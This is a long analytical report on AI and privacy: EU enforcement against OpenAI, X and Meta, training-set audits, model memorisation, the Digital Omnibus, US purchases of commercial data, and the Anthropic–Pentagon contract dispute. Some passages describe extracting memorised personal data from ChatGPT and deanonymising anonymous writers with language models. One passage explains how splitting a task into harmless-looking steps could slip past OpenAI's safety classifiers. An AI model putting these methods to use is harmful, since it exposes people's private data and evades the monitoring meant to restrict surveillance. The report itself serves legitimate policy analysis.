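On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Press reports about the bug led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open an investigation, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (Garante Privacy, 2024). On 30 March, the authority temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

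OpenAI responded to the ban within weeks by publishing a privacy notice, adding an age check and letting users opt out of having their data used for training, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It accused the company of failing to report the data breach, explain its use of data properly or check users' ages. It also alleged that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis before it began processing personal data for training. That allegation concerned collection, while most of the others concerned notice and security. The Garante did not accuse OpenAI of using data for an incompatible purpose or order it to delete a model.

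The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the wrong regulator had made it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main European office in one member state deals mainly with that state's regulator on cross-border matters. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. The Irish Data Protection Commission had recognised OpenAI's new Dublin subsidiary by 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante began formal proceedings.

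The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then, and said it had sent the evidence on continuing ones to Ireland. Judge Damiana Colla ruled that it should have transferred the entire case, because the location of the company's main office at the time of the final decision determines which regulator is responsible. She therefore did not consider whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the result a procedural defeat that in practice amounts to one on the merits. The Garante said at the time that it would need to see the court's reasons before deciding whether to appeal.

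The one-stop shop spares companies from facing dozens of regulators over the same conduct. But on this reading, a company can take a case away from a regulator by opening an office elsewhere during the investigation. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga criticised the ruling in June.

Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also looked into ChatGPT in 2023. By March 2026 none of them had issued a final decision about its launch.

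### X and Grok

The Irish regulator has mostly obtained results without fines. In May 2024 X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. X did not begin letting users opt out until July, and did not offer the option to all of them at once. In August the regulator applied urgently to Ireland's High Court, the first time a lead regulator had used such powers over AI. X agreed to suspend its use of posts from that period, and in September it made this commitment permanent.

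The undertaking stopped X from training Grok on data that it already held and was entitled to keep on its website. It therefore restricted how X used the data, although the regulator's main complaint was that X had started before many people could object. The court ended the case without deciding whether the training was compatible with the purpose for which people had posted. In April 2025 the commission opened a formal inquiry into the training.

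### Meta's public posts

Meta planned to train its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. It paused the plan in June 2024 after discussions with the Irish Data Protection Commission and began training in May 2025. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, in the meantime Meta wrote clearer notices, made it easier to object, and added measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output.

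The regulator mainly addressed how Meta notified people and let them object. It did not require Meta to ask for consent or leave out old posts, and Meta kept almost all of the data it had wanted. How much these measures protect people depends on how many of them see the notice. Someone who stopped using Facebook in 2015 may not open an email from it ten years later. People also cannot change the privacy setting on a friend's post.

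A German consumer organisation tried to stop Meta's training shortly before it began. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on 23 May 2025, after the limited review allowed in urgent cases. It held that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no milder method would work as well. The judges gave weight to the fact that search engines could already find the posts, that Meta was removing details such as full names and phone numbers, and that users could object or make their posts private. On sensitive information about other people, the court reasoned that Meta had to act when the person concerned asked it to.

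This ruling accepted the collection and relied on notice and a right to object to protect users. That approach works for the nurse in Lyon if she still uses Facebook. Her former husband, who may not know that her post exists, has little chance to object to it.

### A training set of 12.8 billion images

People can object only if they know that a developer has their data, which is hard to find out when training sets are large. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images taken from copies of the web made between 2014 and 2022. The researchers found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images showed résumés.

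The makers of the image collection had tried to protect people by running software that finds faces and blurs them. The software found about 90 per cent of faces in the makers' own tests, but the collection is so large that a huge number were left unblurred. Hong and colleagues estimated that the software had missed at least 100 million images of real faces. Anyone who downloads the images can also switch the blurring off. Models trained on blurred images performed about as well on the makers' tests as models trained on the originals, so developers could apparently have left out many faces with little loss of performance.

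The makers intended the collection for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded it and related datasets 2.2 million times. Each download was a list of links, which the user's own software followed to fetch the pictures from the web. If someone removes her name from the list, copies already downloaded do not change.

The makers of LAION-5B, an earlier collection from the same source, also warned against using it in products without careful checks. Companies still trained well-known image generators on parts of it. When one person found her medical records in the collection, one of its makers told her to contact the website that hosted the pictures. Hong and colleagues argue that regulating a widely used training set may work better than dealing with each model built from it.

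### Whether a model contains personal data

The GDPR clearly covers a training set that contains someone's résumé. It is less clear whether the law still applies to the model after training, when the developer may have deleted the résumé and kept only the weights. If the model contains personal data, people can demand access to their data or ask the developer to erase it, and everyone who runs the model needs a legal basis for processing that data.

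In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that language models do not store personal data. Training breaks texts into fragments and records numerical relationships between them, so a model contains no file on a particular person.

Experiments have shown that language models can reproduce some of the text they were trained on. In 2023 researchers led by Milad Nasr asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word for ever. The model sometimes eventually produced passages from its training data instead, and about 17 per cent of the outputs the researchers tested contained memorised personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers. Image models can also reproduce their training data. When other researchers entered the captions of the 350,000 images that recurred most often in Stable Diffusion's training set, they obtained near-copies of about a hundred.

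These results suggest that models memorise only a small share of their training data, and are more likely to memorise repeated examples. The nurse's post probably appeared once, so a model is less likely to have memorised it than an address that appears on hundreds of copied pages. Models may also have memorised more than the researchers' attacks extracted.

While Meta's plans were on hold, the Irish commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for a common position. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, the board concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model built to provide information about the people in its training data, or to imitate a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

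For other models, the board set two conditions. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through ordinary questions, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They should look at how the developer chose and cleaned its data, what it did to prevent memorisation, and how well the model withstood known attacks.

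This test is demanding because it protects each individual. A model that repeats only one text in a million can still fail if that text is someone's medical history. The result also depends on who can access the model. An output filter on a company's website may stop most attempts to extract personal data, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter. The developer has to supply much of the evidence, because outsiders usually cannot see the training data, and tests like those Duan and colleagues tried reveal little about it.

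### Using a model after unlawful training

The board also said that if a developer had no legal basis for training a model, the consequences depend on whether personal data remain in the model and on who runs it.

If a developer unlawfully trained a model on personal data, the data remain in the model, and the developer runs it itself, regulators must judge case by case whether the original violation makes the later use unlawful too. They consider, among other things, whether training and use served separate purposes. If the developer sells the model to a bank, the bank must make its own appropriate check before using it. It should find out, for example, where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. The higher the risk to people, the more thorough the check should be.

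If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier violation does not make its use unlawful. The bank would still need a legal basis for the personal data its customers type in.

This gives developers a strong reason to prevent memorisation, which helps the people whose data is in the training set. It may also let a company keep the commercial benefit of data it had no right to collect. Regulators can still penalise the training itself. The board noted that they may fine a developer and order it to erase the unlawful data or, if proportionate, the model. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered several companies to delete models, but none of the European cases against OpenAI, X and Meta has ended with such an order.

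A bank that buys a model has few ways to examine its training data, so it will probably rely on the seller's documents. The CNIL allows a similar shortcut for public training sets. Developers do not have to investigate everyone who helped to create a set, but they should check that its description names the sources, that it does not obviously come from a crime such as a data leak, that there is no glaring doubt about its lawfulness, and that it contains no sensitive data. Otherwise, they should examine it further.

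### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed making AI training easier in its Digital Omnibus package. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a new Article 88c, which would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems. Another provision would create an exception for sensitive data. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that could not identify the person.

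The European regulators opposed the new definition. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). But the regulators supported the article on AI on condition that lawmakers added safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026).

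The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, opposed that article in April 2026. By June they had changed their position and moved much of its content into recitals, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Recitals are explanatory passages that help courts interpret a law but are not binding.

In September, industry groups argued in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a recital would leave each country to interpret the law differently, and that long and uncertain legal assessments discourage small companies from building AI in Europe. They wanted the article restored without a condition that kept other laws' consent requirements in force, because they feared this condition would make the article useless in practice.

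On 21 October the Council agreed on a text that includes the article again, now numbered 88bis. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies could process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest, but would still have to weigh that interest against those of the people concerned, who would keep their right to object. The Council left the definition of personal data unchanged, but a new article on pseudonymised data (data in which codes replace names) would restore part of the Commission's idea. If a forum sold pseudonymised posts to a developer, they would not count as personal data for the developer as long as the developer could not work out who wrote them.

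The exception for sensitive data combines a rule on collection with a rule on use. Companies could not collect such data deliberately, though some might remain in a training set by accident. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This fallback would be useful for data already in a model's weights, which developers can rarely remove cleanly. But it would also weaken the incentive to search a training set thoroughly beforehand, unless regulators insisted on it.

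Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that privacy groups see the AI article as a "blanket permission". In noyb's *AI* (2026), the activist Max Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation of Europeans". According to noyb, companies could use decades-old chats and posts, including those of people who were never their customers, and American corporations that already hold enormous amounts of data would benefit most. The group adds that the safeguards the Council mentions already apply to all processing.

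noyb is right that the listed safeguards add little. Its claim that companies' interests would automatically prevail is harder to reconcile with Cornelißen's account, in which the balancing test remains. The article would also provide only a legal basis for training, and a legal basis does not by itself make training compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected a post.

The industry groups may also be overstating the change they need. Developers already rely on legitimate interest, and the CNIL, the European Data Protection Board and the court in Cologne all accept that they can. The new article would mainly make it harder for a regulator or court to disagree. That would give developers more certainty, but they would still have to justify each training set.

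None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. However, noyb counts Germany among the text's supporters. The German government's main criticism concerned the protection of trade secrets. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it begin negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission.

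## Military AI contracts and purchased data on Americans

A developer in Europe needs a legal basis to collect someone's location or browsing history, but a US government agency can usually buy such records from a data broker without a judge's approval. The people in the files rarely find out. In early 2026 these purchases became a central issue in a dispute between the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the department from using Claude to analyse purchased bulk data about Americans. The department excluded Anthropic from its supply chain and signed agreements with other companies.

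### How the records reach the government

Location data often pass through several companies before reaching the government. In a letter to the director of national intelligence, Wyden (2024) explained that app developers collect the data from phones and sell them to brokers, who resell them to defence contractors, who resell them to the government.

The Defense Department admits that it buys such data but has not revealed how much. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* gathers what lawmakers and journalists have uncovered. In 2020 Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that gains over 100 billion records a day. The database sometimes includes people's browsing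 history and the contents of their messages.

The NSA buys "netflow" records, which show which computers connected to each other but not what they sent. According to JURIST's *US senator releases letter alleging NSA buys personal data without warrant* (2024), the agency's director, Paul Nakasone, called these records critical to protecting defence companies. Nextgov's *NSA illegally purchases Americans’ internet data without a warrant, senator says* (2024) reported that he also wrote that the NSA does not buy location data from phones known to be used in the United States. But netflow records can be as sensitive as location data. Senator Wyden pointed out that internet metadata can show that someone contacted a suicide hotline or a clinic that prescribes abortion pills by post.

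In a 2022 report, government advisers found that the intelligence agencies could not say how much commercial data they were collecting, what types it included, or what they were doing with it, according to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published its first public report on the purchases in September 2026. It included statistics on the agencies' purchases of sensitive data and some of their spending, according to Sherman's *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (2026). Federal law enforcement has published nothing comparable. The Intercept (2025) reported from contract documents that ODNI has also planned a single portal through which the agencies could use purchased data.

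The Defense Intelligence Agency tried to protect Americans in the location data it bought by restricting how the data could be used. Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021) explains that the data came from around the world and wasn't separated by country. The agency moved the American locations into a separate database, which analysts could search only with permission from its leadership, lawyers and oversight staff. Analysts received permission five times in two and a half years.

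That is very few searches, and the separate database was a real safeguard. But everyone who could grant permission worked for the government, and the agency could have deleted the American records once it had sorted them from the rest.

### The case for buying without a warrant

The agencies argue that *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling on cell-tower records, requires a warrant only when the government compels a company to hand over records, not when a broker sells them willingly.

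The Defense Intelligence Agency also argued that *Carpenter* protects the records of particular people, so buying everyone's records in bulk would not need a warrant. That reading would give people less protection the more of them the government tracked. The agency also noted that the court had expressly declined to consider national security. Mana Azarmi of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, replied that the court had not been asked about national security and that its silence did not amount to permission.

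Ronald Moultrie, the Pentagon official in charge of intelligence, told Wyden that he knew of no law or ruling that required a court order for information that foreign adversaries and private companies could also buy. The data's availability to others is the strongest practical argument for the purchases. If the US government alone had to stop buying, a foreign spy agency could still track American soldiers by their phones, and the Pentagon could not see what that agency saw. However, the US government has powers over Americans that a foreign government lacks, such as arresting them or putting them on an American watchlist.

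*Chatrie*, the June 2026 ruling on Google's location records, makes it harder for the government to argue that people volunteer their locations when they install a weather app. But Google handed over Chatrie's records under a warrant, so the court did not have to consider a sale. Justice Gorsuch's view that the records were Chatrie's own property might help people challenge sales, though an app's terms may give its users weaker rights than Google's did. A challenger would also have to find out that an agency had bought her data.

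Congress could settle the question with an acquisition rule. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar federal agencies, including the Defense Department, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024 with bipartisan support, but the Senate never took it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which contains similar limits, was still pending when Just Security reviewed the rules in 2026.

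Wyden also proposed a narrower limit, based on the Federal Trade Commission's January 2024 action against X-Mode, a broker whose phone location data reached military customers through contractors. The commission held that selling such data is unlawful unless people gave informed consent, including consent to its sale to "government contractors for national security purposes". Wyden asked the intelligence agencies to buy only data that met this standard and to delete the rest. He knew of no company that warned its users of such sales, so in practice his rule might have stopped most purchases of Americans' location data.

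### The 2024 framework

Without a statute, the main rules are the ones intelligence agencies set for themselves. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued its *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025. The framework applies extra safeguards to "sensitive" purchased data. A dataset counts as sensitive if the agency expects it to contain a substantial volume of information that identifies Americans, or more than a trivial amount of data on matters such as their health, religion, politics or daily movements.

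Before buying such data, an agency must check that it has a legitimate need and the legal authority. It must make a reasonable effort to find out where the data came from, and consider whether it could do the same work with filtered or anonymised records. It then weighs the value of the data against the risks. The head of the agency, or a senior official delegated by the head, must approve the purchase and record the reasons. In an emergency, the agency may buy first and do the paperwork promptly afterwards.

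The framework therefore limits acquisition as well as use, and it is stricter than the informal practice it replaced. It also forbids agencies from using the data to disadvantage people because of their religion or race, or to punish them solely for exercising their constitutional rights. But the agency that wants the data makes every decision, and no court or other outside body has to approve a purchase. Just Security objects that the framework does not list location tracking as automatically sensitive and leaves each agency to judge what counts as a "substantial" volume.

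The framework also covers only intelligence agencies, so it may not have applied when Special Operations Command, a military command, bought the prayer app's data.

Under the framework, a dataset can be sensitive because of what it reveals in combination with others. In a statement issued with the original version, ODNI (2024) warned that data people often see as harmless can raise serious privacy concerns when combined and analysed with better tools. A dataset's classification can therefore become outdated as tools improve. A collection of anonymous forum posts might not identify anyone when an agency buys it, but a better model might identify thousands of people from it two years later. The agencies must review new uses of bought data from time to time, but the framework has no specific rules on language models.

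### Naming the writer of an anonymous post

Intelligence agencies combined purchased data long before language models existed. Their software usually linked records that shared a detail, such as a name or phone number. A language model can also use what someone wrote and how they wrote it. Several studies have measured how much a model can infer from this.

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues tested whether language models could guess personal traits from ordinary comments. People labelled the writers of 520 Reddit profiles with traits such as age, sex, income and location, where they could work them out. The models then made their own guesses from the comments. One writer complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, which points to Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

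The best model, GPT-4, matched the labels on its first guess about 85 per cent of the time and within three guesses about 95 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated that it cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and worked 240 times as fast. Running the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool beforehand reduced its accuracy but did not prevent the guesses.

The researchers counted only traits that a person had managed to infer, and the labels were themselves informed guesses, so the results do not show that GPT-4 could guess 85 per cent of anyone's traits. The study's main finding is that a model can make these inferences more cheaply than people can. A detective could always have worked out that the writer lived in Melbourne, but no agency could have paid detectives to read every comment on Reddit. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 was.

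In *Large-scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues used AI to identify people by name rather than guess their traits. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose real identities they could check, removed the details that directly revealed those identities, and asked an AI agent with web access to identify the users. It correctly identified about two-thirds of them, and about 90 per cent of the names it offered were right. Each search cost a few dollars at most.

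The researchers also tried to match profiles across large sets, for example from Hacker News to the professional network LinkedIn. A language model summarised the clues in each profile, a search program found similar profiles, and a model compared the best candidates. In the most successful test, nine out of ten matches this method proposed were correct, and it found 68 per cent of the true matches, compared with almost none for the best method without a language model.

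These users were probably easier to identify than most. The researchers needed to know the right answers, so they picked people who had linked their Hacker News accounts to their real names. Such people may be less careful about what they post. A dissident who never mentions her job or city would be harder to find.

Professional anonymisation did not fully protect people either. In late 2025 Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. Tianshi Li (2026) selected 24 interviews with scientists and used publicly available models with web search to look for the research the scientists described. The models linked six interviews to specific publications, which in some cases identified the scientist.

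All these studies used text, but much of the data the government buys is location data, which was already easy to tie to individuals. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of them.

A language model could supply those places and times. Suppose a woman posts under a false name about a delayed flight from Denver, a half-marathon in Tulsa and a christening in Baltimore. The model can pick out these three events from hundreds of posts, and an ordinary program can search purchased location data for a phone that was at all three. That phone's location at night probably gives her address. Neither the posts nor the location data contained her name, and an agency might have judged each fairly harmless.

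An analyst can also start with a trait and ask who has it. Just Security's examples are asking who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against immigration raids or organise an anti-abortion rally. Some answers will be wrong. If an agency used a system as accurate as Lermen's to name 10,000 anonymous writers, about 1,000 of the names would be wrong. Language models also tend to be overconfident, and an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a true warning more than for acting on a false one.

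### Anthropic's ban on analysing bulk data

Anthropic had supplied Claude for the military's classified networks under a pilot contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows a later court opinion, reports that the company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

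In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept the term. Amodei refused on 26 February.

Anthropic and the Pentagon apparently came close to agreement. According to press reports, Anthropic was willing to let the government use Claude on communications it had collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which contains Section 702, but wanted the contract to forbid analysing bulk commercial data about Americans. In a leaked message to employees, Amodei reportedly wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". Anthropic saw that phrase as the protection against the use it feared most.

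Anthropic was asking for a use rule that depended on how the government had acquired the data. Under the reported terms, an analyst could have asked Claude to summarise an American's emails to a foreign target, but not to search purchased data for the same American's movements. Emails are usually more private than a list of places, but a court approves the procedures for Section 702 data, and auditors check how officials search that data. Purchased data has no comparable outside supervision, so Anthropic was trying to use a contract to make up for the missing acquisition rule.

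Amodei warned that AI can "assemble this scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture" of anyone's life. The studies of anonymous writers support this, at least where people leave enough clues.

The rule would have been difficult to apply because it would have required identifying which records came from brokers, and agencies often combine records from several sources. If an analyst wrote a report based partly on purchased location data, someone would have had to decide whether Claude could read it. Labels like those in Meta's Policy Zones could have helped, but the department would have had to attach them to the data.

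A broad ban could also have blocked useful work. The NSA buys netflow records to protect defence companies from hackers, and analysts can find an intruder only by looking through many connections, most of them innocent. The military also has good reason to check whether commercial location data reveal where its officers live. Anthropic could have allowed such work through narrow exceptions, but each exception would have given the two sides something else to argue about.

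### The Pentagon's objections

The Pentagon gave two main reasons for rejecting Anthropic's restrictions. Its chief technology officer argued that the restrictions were unnecessary because US law and the department's policies already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. Officials also objected to a private company deciding how the military may operate.

The first argument depends on what counts as surveillance. The government does not count its purchases of commercial data, so both sides could agree to ban "mass domestic surveillance" while the Pentagon continued to analyse the movements of millions of Americans. Similar definitions allowed US agencies to store phone calls without having "collected" them. If the Pentagon did not intend to analyse bulk commercial data, the phrase it wanted deleted would have barely restricted it, though it may have wanted to avoid setting a precedent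 for other suppliers.

The objection to private control is more persuasive. Voters can't replace Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president, and a military with eight suppliers could end up with eight different policies. A company might also change its terms during a war. But elected officials had not written a rule on analysing bought data for Anthropic to defer to, and a supplier is normally free to decide what it will not sell. The Pentagon could buy from another supplier instead, as it did.

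### OpenAI's terms of 28 February and 2 March

OpenAI reached its own agreement on the day Hegseth's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents the contract as safer than Anthropic's. The contract allows "all lawful purposes". Its first published version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" as consistent with several named laws and orders.

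The clause added little to existing law. Monitoring that follows any procedure is arguably not "unconstrained," and the government could argue that records anyone can buy are not "private." The clause also referred back to the laws that already allowed the purchases.

On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording that bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The department also said it understood this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of these people, including through the "procurement or use" of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information.

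The new wording is much stronger because it mentions commercial data. Under this contract, the government can no longer argue that the ban doesn't cover analysing someone's location history just because the agency bought the records lawfully. But several words still leave room for disagreement.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the contract probably exclude cases in which Americans' records are included by accident. Suppose an analyst has a purchased file of phones detected near a naval base and asks the model which of them were also at a foreign consulate. He is looking for foreign spies, but most of the phones belong to Americans. The department could call the Americans' records incidental, as it does when an American writes to a Section 702 target. If the analyst then asks where three of the phones are at night, knowing that their owners are American, he is deliberately tracking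 them. The contract leaves unclear whether the ban begins with the first question or the second.

The phrase "procurement or use" covers buying data as well as using them, which is unusual in a software contract. But the sentence containing the phrase explains a limit on what the AI system may do, so it does not stop the department from buying the data or analysing them with another company's model. At most, it bars the department from using OpenAI's system to help buy data for tracking Americans, or to track them with data it already has.

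It is also unclear whether a single query counts as surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act defines electronic surveillance mainly as acquiring communications or other information with a device, so searching stored records would usually fall outside it. The word "use" supports a wider reading, since nobody can use data for surveillance without searching or analysing them. But "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time, so the department might claim that asking once for a list of likely protesters is neither tracking nor monitoring. OpenAI could reply that making such a list from millions of people's records is surveillance in any ordinary sense of the word.

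A location file usually labels each phone with an advertising code instead of a name, but the information is still "identifiable" if a model can work out who owns the phone. As models improve, more data becomes identifiable.

The term "U.S. persons" generally covers citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student in Boston may have no protection under either clause. A government lawyer could also cite the opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", to argue that the ban goes no further than the law does.

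OpenAI said the department had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This restriction may protect Americans more than the disputed wording does, because the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency are among the known buyers of Americans' data, but it does not exclude Special Operations Command.

The company claims that the contract refers to surveillance laws as they exist today, so a later change in the law would not permit more surveillance. The published clauses do not clearly achieve this. They cite a specific version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but name the surveillance laws without excluding later amendments.

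### Classifiers, cloud servers and cleared staff

OpenAI argued that other AI companies had relied mainly on usage policies, which forbid certain uses but do not prevent them. It promised three safeguards in addition to the wording.

OpenAI's first safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that check how people use a model and can flag or block prohibited requests. The company also runs the models only on cloud servers, so the military cannot copy them onto a drone or an isolated laptop and remove the checks. Finally, OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. The company wrote that this would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its limits, which Anthropic could not have done by contract alone.

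These safeguards are an improvement on a promise. They work best when the request itself shows what is wrong, as when an analyst asks for a list of Americans who criticise the president. A request to find every phone that stopped at a certain address on two Saturdays is harder to judge, because the officer could be tracing a bomb-maker in Baghdad or churchgoers in Baltimore. The classifier may not be able to distinguish the two unless the data are labelled with their source and whether the people are American.

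An analyst can also divide a task into steps that each look harmless. He could ask the model to write a general program for matching two tables, then run it himself on purchased data. OpenAI's staff could notice a pattern of such requests only if they saw enough of the work, and the company has not published how many such staff there are or what they are allowed to see.

OpenAI can terminate the contract if it finds a violation. The people whose records the department analysed have no power to do this because they are not parties to the contract, and they would probably never hear of the violation. OpenAI would have to give up a major customer to enforce the rule on their behalf, and what happened to Anthropic may discourage it from doing so.

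### The blacklisting of Anthropic

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government normally uses such powers against suppliers that a foreign adversary might control. Anthropic says the decision cost it billions of dollars in business.

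Anthropic went to two courts to challenge two parallel designations made under different procurement laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California temporarily blocked one of them, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the retaliation claim and found the decision reasonable after Anthropic refused to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted AI model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

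That warning applies better to classifiers than to contract terms. A classifier can block a legitimate request by mistake, whereas a clause about bulk data cannot switch off a model during a battle. By this reasoning, the safeguards that OpenAI considers more enforceable could also be riskier for the military. OpenAI told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. The company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that it conflicts with the California decision (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse predicted that day that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court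 had reversed rulings that had favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

If the September ruling stands, other suppliers will be more reluctant to demand limits on use, because a company that refuses a contract term could lose both its military contracts and its business with contractors that use its models in military systems.

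### Eight new agreements and a new memorandum

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". With eight suppliers, the department can turn to another company when one objects. Some of these companies publish the weights of some of their models, and if the department runs such a model on its own computers, the supplier has no classifier in place and cannot withdraw the model.

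The government's own rules on AI became less detailed soon afterwards. On 5 June the Trump administration replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its accompanying framework, which had set some safeguards but left agencies a lot of discretion. The new memorandum requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy laws but doesn't specify how. A new framework on governance and safeguards was due in September. A general instruction to obey the law changes little for purchased data, because the agencies already consider their purchases and searches lawful.

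A statute could limit analysis no matter which company supplied the model. In March Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Defense Department from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Like the contracts, such a ban would need to define surveillance to include searches of purchased data. The two older bills would instead stop agencies from buying many of the records, leaving fewer for AI to search.

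## AI assistants that remember and agents that read private accounts

Many people tell chatbots about their health and debts and connect agents to their mail, calendars and files, which gives these systems the kind of information that an intelligence agency would have to buy or intercept. Researchers have tested whether models reveal this information only in appropriate contexts, and whether agents read only what a task requires.

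### What an assistant saves, retrieves and sends

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he earns $72,000 a year and takes pills for his blood pressure. The chatbot's software turns each fact into a short statement, such as "The user has mild hypertension", and saves it outside the model. When he starts a new chat, the software adds saved statements to the prompt, the text the model works from. Early systems searched for the few statements that seemed relevant. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) explains that models can now read such long prompts that developers often include the whole list. The prompt may therefore mention the man's hypertension even when he asks for help with a letter to his landlord.

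An agent reads accounts through tools, which are programs that search a mailbox or open a file for it. Whatever a tool returns also goes into the prompt, usually for the rest of the task. The data can then leave in the agent's answer, in an email or web form, or in a request to another company's agent. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks her assistant to book a trip. The assistant reads her calendar and passes her name and dates to a travel agent's software, which passes them to a hotel's software, though she may know only about the assistant.

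A developer can limit what the system saves, what it puts in the prompt or what it sends out. Limiting the prompt restricts collection by the model but not by the company, which may still hold everything left out of the prompt.

### Private facts in the wrong letter

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested a pure use rule, in which the model has access to everything and must select what to reveal. They invented ten people with about 147 facts each, on topics such as work, money, health and legal troubles. The model received all of a person's facts and a task, such as applying to a bank for a loan or describing symptoms at an emergency room. A fact could be necessary in one message and improper in another, as contextual integrity predicts.

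GPT-5 labelled which facts belonged in which message, in the roles of three people with strict, moderate and relaxed views on privacy. The researchers counted only the facts that received the same label in all three roles, and used another model to check what each message revealed. They ran every task five times and counted a fact as a violation if the tested model revealed it even once where it did not belong.

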